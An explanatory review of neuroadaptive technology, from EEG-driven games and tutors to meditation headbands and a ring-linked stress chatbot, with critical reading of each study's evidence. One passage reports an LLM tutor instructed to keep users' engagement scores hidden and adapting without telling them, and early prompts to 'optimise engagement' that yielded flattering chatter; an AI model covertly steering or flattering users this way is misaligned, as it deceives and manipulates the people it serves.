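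A preliminary test with six people suggests that the handle may have supplied much of the same information. The force players exerted on it correlated more strongly with their self-rated arousal (0.71) than their overall level of skin conductance did (0.57). Heart rate rose with difficulty but did not correlate significantly with any feeling players reported.

The designers also wanted players to feel more skilful rather than assisted, so the robot pushed only after the player had started to move in the right direction. The high rating for control may therefore partly reflect how well the designers hid the robot's help.

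### A piano lesson that waits for spare capacity

Lessons have a clearer measure of success than games, because a teacher can check what the pupil has learned. In *Learn Piano with BACh*, Yuksel and colleagues (2016) used fNIRS on the forehead to estimate how hard people were working as they learned a Bach chorale. Their system, Brain Automated Chorales (BACh), began with one line of the music and added another when the estimated workload fell below a threshold. The designers took this as a sign that the pupil had mastered the material and had capacity to spare.

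Sixteen people each learned one piece with BACh and another in their usual way. They played more accurately and faster after learning with BACh, and said they liked the timing of the changes.

BACh produced a better result than any of the games, but the brain signal may not explain the gain. BACh also divided the piece into steps and decided when to move on, while pupils in the comparison condition had to organise their own practice. Moving pupils on with a timer, a count of wrong notes or a "next" button might have worked as well. BACh adds a line when the fNIRS reading falls, but readings can also fall when people give up under very high workload, so it could add another line for a pupil who is already lost.

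### What a yoked control isolates

In all four of these studies, the changes in the task might have helped even if someone else's body signals had triggered them. This problem is common. Even among the 17 studies with a control condition that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed, ten compared the loop only with alternatives such as no intervention or a non-adaptive system. The other seven used a placebo or blinding, which keeps people from knowing which version they have. Sample sizes ranged from three to 173 people.

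A yoked control addresses this problem by giving both partners the same amount and order of variety, so the difference between them is whether the changes fit the player's own state.

If the first player does better than the yoked partner, the loop may have helped the first player, or the badly timed changes may have hurt the partner. Telling these apart requires a third group with no changes. A yoked control also can't show whether a brain signal works better than a simpler trigger such as the score. That would take another group whose difficulty changes followed their own scores.

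The reviewers point to one study in which yoked partners improved about as much as people in the loop, and they ask whether periodic variation in the task is enough to produce the improvement. The study is most likely a 2002 article by Mikulka, Scerbo and Freeman. That article appears to report the monitoring experiment Freeman had described to NASA, in which lines flashed faster or slower according to the EEG. The negative-feedback group and its yoked partners also had very similar levels of theta and alpha, which suggests that the changing pace itself shaped their brain activity, regardless of whose EEG controlled it.

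Freeman also ran two groups at a constant pace, and the slow group detected more targets than the fast group throughout. He reported these groups separately from the adaptive ones, so it is unclear whether a constant slow pace would have worked as well as the loop.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that timing matters more in some tasks than in others. Freeman's volunteers all did the same dull task for 40 minutes and probably tired in similar ways, so a schedule that suited one person would roughly suit the others. A personal signal should be more useful where people's states differ or change suddenly, and where a badly timed change does more harm. NASA's tracking experiment fits this account, since people whose own EEG controlled the joystick tracked better than their yoked partners, but a later experiment with more tasks found no such advantage.

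The reply is plausible, and designers could test it by comparing the schedules that different people's signals produce. If the schedules are similar, one recorded schedule would work for everyone. If they differ widely and yoked partners, who receive someone else's schedule, still do as well as people who receive their own, the timing probably doesn't matter for that task.

Good timing may not be enough. Kulkarni and Kuber describe a sleep study in which the system correctly detected the target state and delivered stimulation at the right moment, but memory got worse in people with high cognitive ability. The reviewers think the system missed a difference in arousal in that group.

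### When the feedback is fake

A related problem with neurofeedback is that people may feel better just because they believe they are controlling their brain activity. The review's main example is Naas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics, illusion of success and age interactions*. They asked 24 people to calm their minds and told them that four oval shapes on a screen would grow as they succeeded. The shapes' size did not depend on the EEG. In two sessions the shapes grew steadily with some random variation, and in the other two they only fluctuated.

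When the shapes grew to falsely signal success, people rated their workload about 17 points lower on a 100-point scale and were slightly more motivated. The false feedback also affected the strength of their brain waves in the lower alpha band. A real system that measured alpha and praised the user would therefore be partly measuring the user's response to its own praise.

Naas and colleagues compared fake success feedback with fake failure feedback and showed that apparent success makes the task feel easier. Nobody in the study received real feedback, so Kulkarni and Kuber go too far when they list it as evidence that fake feedback produced improvements comparable to those from real feedback.

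*Alpha activity neuromodulation induced by individual alpha-based neurofeedback learning in ecological context* describes an experiment in which 48 healthy people trained for 12 weeks to raise their alpha activity with a wearable EEG device. The device gave 25 of them sounds based on their own alpha activity, while the other 23 heard sounds generated by people in the first group. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was in which group. Alpha activity rose across sessions only in the group that heard sounds based on their own activity. Anxiety fell and feelings of relaxation rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

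The real signal was therefore necessary for changing brain activity but not for feeling better. Someone who bought such a device to relax could benefit from it and wrongly credit the sensor. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* offers a possible explanation. In that study, people's impression that they had succeeded accounted for the effect on their mood, whether or not they had changed activity in the brain region they were training.

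### Delay, setting and new users

A loop that outperforms its yoked control in the laboratory may still fail elsewhere, and delay is one reason. Nine studies in the review measured delay, reporting figures from 15 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds, but the shortest covers only the time a device took to run its model. The user's wait also includes the time it takes to collect a reading, which was five seconds in the first adaptive Tetris, and the time a person takes to respond to the change. Labonte-Lemoyne and colleagues suspect that their two-second window was too short to capture how players felt about a new speed.

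All the reviewed systems also reacted only after a state had begun. A delay of a few seconds probably matters little to a bored piano student. In driving, though, Kulkarni and Kuber put the usual time between a detectable change in the car's path and a possible collision at two to five seconds, so a slow system could react too late.

Most of the reviewed studies took place in laboratories, and the rest used simulators (19 per cent) or clinical settings (7 per cent). None tested a system in everyday life. Laboratory EEG systems typically need 15 to 30 minutes of preparation by a technician. Consumer headsets go on in seconds but make poorer contact with the scalp, especially through hair. No study ran the same analysis on both kinds of equipment to measure how much less accurate the cheaper headsets are.

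The third difficulty is that brain signals vary between people and from day to day. The review's accuracies, which reach 82 to 96 per cent, come from models tested on the same people who supplied the training data. No study showed that a system stayed accurate from one session to the next. The first adaptive Tetris accounted for individual differences by comparing each player's signals with a baseline recorded beforehand. The face-reading version also used a baseline, but its designers wanted it to adjust its triggers to each player during play, rather than in a separate session beforehand. For some players, the triggers drifted to values that no brain could produce.

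## An AI tutor that reads engagement from an EEG headband

BACh, the piano tutor, could only choose among four prepared versions of a piece. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes a new reply to every message, so a tutor that runs on one can change its depth, tone and format without anyone preparing the alternatives. *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, connected an LLM to a consumer EEG headband. The tutor raised people's engagement index slightly compared with an ordinary chatbot, but their quiz and essay marks barely differed.

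### From headband to prompt

The learner wears a Muse 2 headband, which has two dry electrodes on the forehead, two behind the ears and a reference electrode between them. It sends the signal over Bluetooth to a web page, which keeps frequencies between 1 and 30 Hz, removes mains hum and calculates the engagement index (beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power).

Raw values of the index differ a lot between people, so the system first finds each person's range. For two minutes the learner sits still and relaxes. For another two, the learner plays a silent word game in which each new word starts with the last letter of the one before ("elephant", then "tiger"). The lowest and highest scores from these tasks become the learner's minimum and maximum, and the system expresses every later score E as a position between them:

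normalised score = (E − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

With a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.8, a reading of 0.5 gives a score of (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. If a clenched jaw during the word game raised the maximum to 1.3, the same reading would give 0.2, and every score for the rest of the session would be half its proper value. The formula can also give scores outside the 0 to 1 scale described in the model's instructions. With the original maximum of 0.8, a reading of 0.9 gives 1.2.

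During the lesson, the system averages the index over the previous 15 seconds and updates it every second. It freezes the score when the learner starts typing, because typing disturbs the signal and the team wanted to capture the reaction to the reply on the screen. The window may miss that reaction. If a learner reads a long answer and then spends 20 seconds thinking of a question, the score covers only the thinking.

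The software adds the frozen score to the learner's message without showing it to the learner, then sends both to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time. The model writes a reply, and the learner's reaction to it produces the next score, so the loop runs once per message.

### Leaving the rule to the model

NASA's loops and the adaptive games followed explicit rules, such as speeding up when a signal crossed a threshold. In pilot tests, Baradari and colleagues similarly assigned a teaching strategy to each range of engagement scores, but people varied too widely in what they found helpful. The team instead put general advice in the system prompt, the instructions an LLM follows throughout a conversation, and let GPT-4 Turbo choose how to respond to a score such as 0.3 or 0.7.

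According to that advice, learners with high scores enjoy complex, scientific, in-depth material, while those with low scores need something to be curious about, such as a story, an interesting fact or a challenge. The team also listed ways to raise the score, including analogies, storytelling, an energetic or scientific tone, and bold type for keywords. They asked the model to work out, as the conversation went on, how each person reacts, which is a version of Fairclough's second-order adaptation.

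The team published condensed examples of the tutor's replies about the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in 19th-century China. At a score of 0.1, the tutor invited the learner to imagine the scene and, after a second question, asked which parts of the history intrigued them most. At 0.9, it gave dates, causes and consequences in a dense paragraph. The reply at 0.5 looks much more like the one at 0.9 than like the one at 0.1.

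This loop has no target score. When the score is low, the model is supposed to offer something more stimulating, which is negative feedback. When the score is high, it is supposed to offer more scientific material, which the advice also lists as a way to raise the score, so the feedback is positive. The advice includes no instruction to ease off because a score is too high.

MIT Media Lab's project page, *NeuroChat*, describes a tutor that simplifies its explanations when people struggle. Like any chatbot, the model could do that if a learner's messages showed confusion. But no value of the engagement score means "struggling", and the advice for a low score includes offering a challenge.

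### Slightly higher engagement, the same marks

The team recruited 30 people, mostly from academic backgrounds, with an average age of 32. They excluded six for missing or poor EEG data and one for not following instructions. That leaves 23, but they report analysing 24. Each person spent 20 minutes learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and 20 minutes learning about the Taiping Rebellion, one topic with the neuroadaptive tutor and the other with an ordinary GPT chatbot. The researchers varied the order of both topics and chatbots. After each lesson, participants took a quiz, unexpected the first time, and wrote an essay for 15 minutes.

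The researchers rescaled each person's engagement scores using that person's own average and spread, then analyzed them with a linear mixed model, which accounts for repeated measurements from the same people. Scores were 0.186 standard deviations higher with the neuroadaptive tutor (p = 0.063). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the tutor had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. In interviews, many people said they had changed their approach in the second session because they now expected a quiz, so the team added session order to the model. With that change, the estimated difference rose to 0.216 standard deviations and p fell to 0.029.

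Adjusting for session order is reasonable, but the result is significant only with the adjustment, which the team describes as a response to the interviews and not as part of a plan. If there were equal amounts of data from people who started with each chatbot, the adjustment would not change the estimate. The change suggests that exclusions or missing data upset this balance. Even the larger estimate is only about a fifth of the normal variation in a person's own score.

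| Test | Neuroadaptive tutor | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 61.02% | 60.66% |
| Essay (out of 25) | 18.27 | 17.69 |

Neither difference was significant, though the tests weren't very sensitive. The quiz counted only questions whose answers had come up in the person's own conversation, so a chatbot would gain nothing by covering more material. This may have hidden an advantage of the ordinary chatbot, whose replies several people described as denser. Fifteen of the essay's 25 points went to structure, style, spelling and grammar, which a short lesson on dinosaurs is unlikely to improve. Twenty-four people with one session each would also be too few to reveal a modest benefit.

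Baradari and colleagues suggest that the benefits might build up over time, because motivated people keep studying. They cite an earlier vocabulary experiment in which AI personalisation also raised motivation without improving learning in the short term. This is plausible, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test it.

### A tour guide or a textbook

Fourteen of the 24 people described the neuroadaptive tutor as more lifelike, creative or engaging than the ordinary chatbot, and one called it "very fun, like a tour guide". Seven said it encouraged curiosity or deeper thinking.

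Eight people preferred the ordinary chatbot's structured, textbook style, including a scientist who was used to reading that way. Others found the tutor repetitive, or resented its follow-up questions when they wanted an answer. Two thought its scattered replies made facts harder to memorise, and one found having to keep answering stressful. Two people favoured both systems, the ordinary chatbot for facts and the tutor for its style.

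The team reports a significant increase in self-reported engagement, but supports it with these interview themes and not with a statistical comparison of ratings.

One participant compared the two chatbots to learning for personal interest and studying for an exam. The engagement index doesn't measure which of these goals a learner has. Two people with identical scores could want opposite replies, and either could resolve this by telling the chatbot their goal.

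### What did the headband contribute?

The ordinary chatbot had a few generic sentences of instructions about being clear, patient and encouraging, while the neuroadaptive tutor had about a page of teaching advice. The tutor told stories, asked questions and invited learners to explain ideas in their own words. With that advice, it would probably still have reminded people of a tour guide even if its engagement score had been stuck at 0.5.

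Separating the advice from the EEG would take four versions of the tutor:

| Instructions | Score in the prompt | What a comparison with the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | |
| Teaching advice | None | The effect of the advice |
| Teaching advice | Another learner's | The effect of a changing score, whoever it came from |
| Teaching advice | The learner's own | The effect of fitting replies to this learner's signal |

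Baradari and colleagues compared only the top and bottom rows, so their result combines all three effects. The third row is the yoked control, and in NASA's experiments the benefit sometimes disappeared in comparisons with that control.

A change of prompt can alter behaviour without any sensor in the loop. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, 2026), 48 high-school students used ChatGPT with three sets of instructions: give only hints, explain the approach and give the answer, or give only the solution. The students differed significantly across the three in how they got started, how they worked through problems and how much stress they showed. Their EEG, recorded with a consumer headband, did not differ significantly. Khurana and Liew rated the behaviour themselves, and their prompts differed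 more sharply than the two in the MIT experiment, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Still, observers in the room noticed differences that the headband did not reliably detect.

*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* used the same engagement index as the MIT tutor and compared real feedback with random feedback. In the experiment, 22 sighted volunteers looked for objects on a virtual desk through a simulation of the crude vision that a retinal implant provides. After each attempt during training, 12 of them saw a rating based on their own engagement index, and the other 10 saw a random rating. Aiming error fell by 7.18 degrees (40 per cent) with real feedback and by 6.86 degrees with random feedback, so practice produced nearly all of the gain. The index didn't differ reliably between the groups either. However, the sample could have detected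 only a large effect, and the volunteers received reports on their own state, whereas the MIT tutor changed the lesson.

Even a yoked control would not show whether EEG improves on the information a chatbot already has, such as how long the user takes to reply, how short the messages are getting, and whether the last question repeats an earlier one. Bruno and Santos (2026), in *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces*, plan to make that comparison for a system that chooses how to lay out text for people with different reading abilities. One version will keep a fixed format, another will adapt to the user's answers and response times, and a third will use the same adaptive policy plus EEG. They will also scramble the EEG labels to see whether the third version gains anything from chance or added complexity.

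They will count the system as a success only if the EEG changes its decisions and those changes improve comprehension beyond what the behavioural version achieves. If the signal is poor, the system falls back on behaviour. They haven't yet run any of this, and their first pilot, with about 30 adults, will not involve EEG.

### When a higher score is a bad sign

Even if the tutor's replies did raise the index, the learner could be either absorbed or lost and working hard to catch up. Baradari and colleagues cite a study in which medical students struggling with a reasoning task had the highest engagement scores. They acknowledge that their system can't distinguish productive engagement from confusion, frustration or overload.

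The feedback loop could make a confused learner more confused. Straining to follow would produce a high engagement score, and the model is told that people with high scores enjoy more complex material. Its next reply might then be harder, which would keep the learner straining and the score high. The learner could stop this by typing "I don't understand", but the tutor was meant to spare people from having to explain their state.

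Strain can also lower the index by raising frontal theta, which the Muse's two forehead electrodes could pick up. An overloaded learner would then look disengaged and might receive a challenge. The prompt adds to the confusion by describing the same number as engagement, arousal and cognitive load.

Muscle noise is also a problem, and the team says averaging can't remove it completely. A tutor that made people smile might raise beta power through facial muscle activity alone, and its score would rise even if no one was thinking harder. The experiment can't rule this out, because the measure of success was the same index the system acted on.

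A classroom experiment found a similar gap between brain signals and learning. Adusumilli, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *Preference vs. Performance*, taught 37 graduate students a half-hour module in one of four sessions. The first session was an ordinary lecture, and in the others the teaching format changed when the engagement index of the students wearing EEG fell below a threshold. Only two students in each session wore it, so their readings determined when the format changed for a class of up to 14. Marks rose for 38 per cent of students and fell for 41 per cent, and the overall change was not significant.

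The researchers also trained a model to tell from the EEG whether the format matched a student's stated preference, such as visual or hands-on. It was right 83 per cent of the time with a research-grade device and 56 per cent with a consumer headset, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Adusumilli and colleagues conclude that preference alters engagement even when it doesn't improve marks.

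The data don't fully support that conclusion. Nobody asked the students how engaged they felt during the lesson, and each device supplied data from only four people. Nearly three-quarters of the class preferred hands-on learning, so for most students a "matched" format probably meant moving about. EEG picks up movement very easily, so the model may have learned to recognise movement rather than engagement.

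### What "optimise engagement" produced

The pilot tests for the MIT experiment are relevant to the question of influence. Early versions of the prompt asked the model to optimise for engagement, and the replies were overly casual and upbeat. The team considered this a misinterpretation of "engagement" and got more suitable teaching by presenting the score as a proxy for cognitive load instead.

It may not have been much of a misreading. A cheerful, chatty style is a sensible way to hold someone's attention, and the instruction didn't mention learning. With the same headband and formula, a change of wording could make the tutor teach students instead of flattering them, or the reverse. Anyone judging such a system would need to read its instructions, because the sensor reveals very little about what the system is meant to do. The team describes this episode in a couple of sentences without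 measurements, so it is an observation rather than a finding.

Participants knew they were wearing an EEG headband, but not that the chatbot was adapting to them. The software hid the engagement score from them, and the system prompt told the model not to disclose it or comment on it. The researchers also gave the on-screen controls vague names so that nobody would guess their purpose ("Mood Mode" turned the adaptation on).

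There was a good scientific reason not to tell participants that the tutor was responding to their brain signals. People who believe this may feel more engaged for that reason alone, as they did when growing shapes falsely indicated that they had calmed their minds. An ethics board approved the study, and the public project page explains how the tutor works. But in the experiment, the tutor adapted to people for 20 minutes at a time with little sign that they noticed. Baradari and colleagues mention one participant who guessed, saying that the chatbot "sees that you're not engaged". The same person liked how it described their feelings, which suggests that the model may not have kept strictly to its instructions.

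### Jokes for a wandering reader

A later proposal aims more explicitly to recapture attention. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) describes a planned system that would combine the engagement index with eye movements, blinks and pupil size to sort the user into one of five states every second. Each state would have its own style of reply.

| Detected state | Planned response |
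|---|---|
| High attention | Long, technical explanations, with optional further reading |
| Stable attention | Balanced replies, with an occasional easy question |
| Dropping attention | Shorter paragraphs, light games, humour or unexpected questions |
| Cognitive overload | Short summaries in steps, and suggestions to take a break |
| Distraction | One brief message at a time, surprising facts, animated icons |

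Unlike the MIT tutor, this design treats overload as a separate state and responds by easing off, but it may not be able to detect overload. To collect training data, Zhang would have ten students do a different task for each state, such as copying out a sentence repeatedly for dropping attention, or doing timed mental arithmetic while memorising words for overload. Fairclough's objection to the sluggish mouse applies here too, because a classifier could score well by distinguishing typing from arithmetic and then fail on someone who is bored with a chatbot. Zhang would check the labels by asking students to rate their own attention every 30 to 60 seconds, which should help.

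The planned trial compares the adaptive chatbot with an ordinary one in 20 students, so it would have the same weakness as the MIT study. Its measures of engagement include time on task and the number of follow-up requests. A joke or a surprising fact could increase both without helping the students, and entertainment apps try to increase much the same measures. The tasks include weighing up a decision and debating a controversial issue, where a well-timed surprise might affect which considerations people attend to as well as how alert they are. Zhang intends to tell users what data the system collects and to let them opt out. Neither study appears to have produced published results.

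The MIT project has not published a follow-up trial either. Baradari and colleagues list only the 2025 paper on their publications page. MIT Media Lab reports that it is piloting other EEG measures, is looking for learning platforms to work with, and has not tested the tutor in classrooms. European law restricts the use of systems that infer emotions there. The lab doesn't intend the tutor for anyone under 18. On its *NeuroChat Public Release Waitlist* form, it cites the gain in engagement and invites people to register for a public version.

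*GuideAI* (Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, is the closest thing to a successor, and it did find better learning. It describes an LLM tutor that tracks gaze, pupil size, heart-rate variability and posture, and photographs the learner's handwritten notes every minute. When attention lapses, the tutor asks a question to spark curiosity, such as "What if we doubled the sample size?", or suggests a quick stretch. For stress, it offers reassurance or a breathing exercise. Twenty-five people used it for one topic and a non-adaptive version for another. With the adaptive tutor, they scored an average of 16.5 percentage points higher on problem-solving and 10.3 points higher on recall. The gains were largest in lessons with images, where problem-solving scores rose from 48 to 78 per cent, and small in lessons with video.

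These are big effects for a tutor, but feedback on the notes may explain much of them. The system sent each image of the notes to a second AI model, which checked them for correctness, and the tutor then corrected mistakes such as confusing labelled with unlabelled data. The control version used the same sensors but gave no corrections. Correcting notes is ordinary teaching and doesn't require heart or pupil data.

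Shukla and colleagues calculate each mental state from how far the body signals deviate from baseline, ignoring the direction. A pupil that shrinks well below its usual size therefore adds as much to the estimate of cognitive load as one that widens, although only widening is the accepted sign of mental effort. If the software follows the formula, it could respond to a drowsy learner's shrunken pupils by simplifying the lesson.

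## Meditation headbands and a stress chatbot linked to a ring

The MIT tutor took its EEG from a Muse 2, a headband that InteraXon sells for meditation. During meditation, an app turns the wearer's EEG into sound, and the wearer tries to change the sound by becoming calmer.

*Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment* describes a session with the Muse S. The default soundscape is a rainforest. Storms and hard rain indicate a wandering mind, wind and soft rain indicate a neutral state, and dripping water and birdsong indicate calm focus. Afterwards the app shows how many bird chirps the wearer earned, the percentage of time spent calm, and the number of "recoveries" from an active state.

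InteraXon keeps its algorithm private. Treves, Bajwa and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation*, think it probably rewards alpha and theta waves, after software has removed traces of muscle and eye activity. If so, a meditator who earned a lot of birdsong would tend to get a low engagement score from the tutor that uses the same headband, because alpha and theta form the denominator of the engagement index.

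Other products reward a heart signal. HeartMath's devices score "coherence", a smooth rise and fall in heart rate that slow breathing produces. *Perspectives on Technology-Assisted Relaxation Approaches to Support Mind-Body Skills Practice* describes a handheld version whose light changes from red to blue to green, and a computer game that rewards the user with a balloon ride. Unyte's IOM2 measures the pulse at the ear and moves a game forward when the user breathes slowly.

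*Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (Bose, 2026) reviewed these products in May 2026. They only just qualify as neuroadaptive, because they respond within a session and without a command. The Muse S and the HeartMath devices mostly change how they display the user's signal, leaving the user to work out how to respond. The IOM2 goes slightly further by advancing people through a set of breathing exercises.

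### A reward for the wrong thing

Bose, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, argues that all these devices have a misspecified reward. The term comes from machine learning, where a designer who can't measure the real goal rewards a proxy, and the program gets good at the proxy. Here the learner is the wearer's brain. Bose writes the problem as follows:

arg max E[R] ≠ arg max E[V]

R is the device's score, V is the benefit the wearer wants, and E is the average over many sessions. "Arg max" picks out the strategy that does best, so the formula describes a device whose highest-scoring strategy isn't the most beneficial one. Some invented numbers show the idea:

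| How the wearer spends the session | Calm score | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Following the breath and returning to it after each distraction | 60 | 8 |
| Counting slow breaths while thinking about work | 70 | 3 |
| Drifting toward sleep | 80 | 1 |

A wearer guided only by the score would end up dozing and count it as progress. This argument holds only if the feedback is strong enough to teach people something and this shortcut is easier to find than the skill. Both conditions would need to be tested for each device, and Bose presents no new data.

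### Which shortcuts have evidence behind them

In the simplest failure, the score measures the wrong thing from the start. Bose notes that calm EEG also appears in people who are drowsy or feel detached from themselves, and that heart-rate coherence rises in early sleep. A user can get a high breathing score on the IOM2, which Bose has tried, while planning a shopping list.

Bose also goes too far in stating that no evidence links high Muse scores to better meditation. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* reviews a study in which the headband's readings of mind-wandering were linked to mistakes in counting breaths. Readings from home practice explained about 30 per cent of the variation in how mindful people rated themselves. The score therefore contains some information, but it could become uninformative as people learn to aim for the birdsong. This would be an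 example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Bose also worries that people will find tricks that raise their calm score. Muscles affect EEG, so a wearer might stumble on a facial expression or head position that the app classes as calm, and settle into it without realising. For clinical neurofeedback, Bose cites a consensus paper on study design for the claim that some trainees produce the rewarded frequency through posture or facial tension. For headbands, the jaw example is based on reasoning, and Bose cites no study that found a wearer doing this. The Muse software is designed to filter out muscle activity, and clenching the jaw adds beta power, which is unlikely to raise a calm score. Relaxing the jaw seems a more likely trick, and it would do no harm.

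The heart speeds up on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath, and slow breathing enlarges the swing. In *Psychophysiological effects of slow-paced breathing at six cycles per minute*, Laborde, Allen and colleagues (2021) had 112 people each breathe six times a minute, well below the usual 12 to 20, both with and without a live display of their heart rate. Beat-to-beat variability rose either way, and the display made no significant difference to it. After breathing slowly, people felt calmer and more in control, but their mood was less pleasant than before. A user can therefore raise their heart rate variability just by following a breathing rate, and it can rise while their mood worsens.

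Calling this a shortcut seems harsh, because heart-rate biofeedback is meant to teach slow breathing. Bose accepts that such training has moderate effects on stress and anxiety. The experiment is better evidence against buying the sensor than against breathing slowly.

Bose finds emotional suppression the most concerning shortcut. Someone who learns to suppress their feelings may sweat less and show a quieter EEG, and the device would reward this as if it were equanimity. The supporting study looked at intensive meditators, not device users, and found that some had suppressed emotions while believing they were becoming calmer. The argument also doesn't fit every product. Bose writes that suppression lowers the low-frequency part of heart-rate variability, but breathing six times a minute strengthens that part, so suppression would probably lower a coherence score.

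### What happens to people who wear the headbands

The last failure Bose lists is that wearers may lose their gains when they take the device off. Trials of consumer headbands suggest that wearers may not learn to change the signal in the first place.

Treves and colleagues pooled 16 randomised trials with 763 people and five smaller experiments in which the same people meditated with and without feedback. Most of the trials compared a headband with an ordinary mindfulness app. Headband users reported slightly less distress, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. They did no better on mindfulness, cognitive tests or physical measures such as heart-rate variability. The feedback also did not shift the brain signals it was meant to train, though only four of the 16 trials reported them.

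This weakens Bose's account of a brain that efficiently games its reward, since gaming a score requires changing it, but it doesn't help the manufacturers either. Treves and colleagues suggest that the small drop in distress may come from people's faith in brain technology, and the neurofeedback trials with sham signals also suggest this. Nineteen of the 21 studies didn't check for adverse effects, so we can't tell from this evidence whether people develop suppression or any other bad habit.

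Bose proposes a device that sounds a neutral tone only when EEG suggests that the mind has begun to wander, and never rewards calm. It would count as a success if, after six weeks of training with the tone, people noticed distraction sooner without the device than they did before training. Testing people without the device is a good idea, and few studies make it the main outcome. The tone solves less than Bose claims, because silence can also work as a reward, and a wearer could learn whatever posture keeps the device quiet. The design would also estimate distraction from EEG in one phase and only from app prompts in the final one, which makes the two phases hard to compare.

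### A chatbot that remembers the body

The Oura Ring records heart rate, sleep and activity, and calculates daily figures such as "readiness" (how recovered the body is) and minutes of high stress. It doesn't use sounds as feedback. The ring adjusts its baselines to the wearer over the first weeks, which personalises the measurements, but the wearer still reads the figures and decides what, if anything, to do.

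*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) tested a chatbot that had access to the ring's data. Sixty adults from a university community chatted about a recent source of stress every other day for four weeks, up to 13 times. Thirty wore the ring and used this chatbot, and the other 30 used one that had access only to past conversations. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and taught short exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, a form of psychotherapy built around practical skills. The researchers didn't randomise the groups, and assignment depended on which flyer people had answered, how many rings were available, and quotas.

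The ring produced roughly 160 measurements a day, too many for the model to use directly. Software compared the day before each chat with the person's own average and wrote a plain sentence about each change, treating anything under 5 per cent as stable. The model then summarised these sentences cautiously. It also received the eight statements most relevant to what the person had just written, with hints such as offering a body-calming exercise when heart or breathing patterns suggested tension. If the person's account conflicted with the data, the prompt instructed the model to give priority to the person's account. The body data stayed fixed during a chat, so the feedback loop completed a cycle about once every two days.

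| Measure | With ring data | Conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress at the start (0 to 40) | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Perceived stress after 12 chats | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Estimated gain in pleasant feeling per chat, early in the study (scale of 1 to 9) | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |
| Chats that named TIPP, a set of body-calming exercises | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| People who praised tailored replies | 44.4% | 14.3% |

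The ring's data changed the conversations. The chatbot mentioned activity in 72 per cent of chats and sleep in 68 per cent, and people found it more personal, but they didn't rate its recommendations any higher.

The results don't show that the ring helped. Stress fell significantly from its starting level only in the ring group, but the relevant test compares the two groups' rates of decline. Over 12 chats, stress fell about 2.3 points more in the ring group, which wasn't a significant difference (the confidence interval ran from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less). The ring group also started with higher stress, and people who start high tend to drift back toward the average. The sample could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

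People felt better after chatting with either version. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest this may be because both chatbots led people through reflection and offered a brief exercise. The timing of the ratings probably contributed too, since participants gave the "before" rating just after recalling and writing about a stressful event. Some of the improvement might have happened if they had spent the ten minutes doing almost anything else, but the study had no group that skipped the chat for comparison.

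Heart rate averaged 76 beats a minute during conversations, compared with 81 in the hour before and 80 in the hour after. The researchers don't attribute the dip to the chatbot. They had readings from 107 chats but from 290 of the hours on either side, so they weren't comparing the same occasions. They also didn't adjust for movement, and walking to a desk, sitting down to type and walking away would produce the same dip. The other group had no ring, so nobody knows whether their heart rates fell too.

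Almost half of the ring group reported sensor or tracking problems, and errors also appeared in the conversations. The chatbot described one person's sleep as bad, although they had slept well and had a high sleep score. Shimgekar and colleagues recommend that chatbots phrase readings as questions, because people are less likely to correct something stated as fact.

### When a reading changes what it measures

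A wrong stress reading can cause real stress through positive feedback. Suppose a wristband displays "stressed" when the wearer is only excited. The wearer believes it, becomes uneasy, and sweats more. The next reading is higher, and this time the label is correct.

The first step, believing the label, has experimental support. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) compared three ways of presenting skin-conductance data to 64 people. One version described the signal as "alert and engaged", another as "stressed", and the third gave no interpretation. The labels significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants described strategies for testing the system, but some still overrode their own judgment because they thought it had privileged information. If the label shifts what people report, asking them whether it was right will make the device look more accurate than it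 is.

Accurate feedback can also worsen the state it measures. MoodWings, a bracelet for drivers, had a butterfly whose wings beat faster as the wearer's stress rose. According to *Wearable Computing for Health and Fitness* (2015), it improved driving, but seeing their own stress could make wearers feel more stressed.

The body's response doesn't always match what a person feels. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, people heard a falsely fast heartbeat before receiving electric shocks. They judged identical shocks to be more intense and unpleasant, while their actual heart rates slowed in anticipation. A device that relied on heart rate alone could have misclassified them as calm.

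### A heartbeat that was not the wearer's

EmotionCheck, a wrist device that Jean Costa and colleagues at Cornell University described in 2016, used this effect deliberately, tapping out a slow heartbeat to calm people in stressful situations. *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* (Zhao, Arora and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting series of experiments. In the first, apparently the EmotionCheck study, the researchers told participants that the vibration was their real heart rate, and the effect was large, at just over one standard deviation (d = 1.07). In a later double-blind experiment, they told participants that the beat might or might not be their own. Across the series, people who felt the slower beat reported less anxiety than people who felt nothing.

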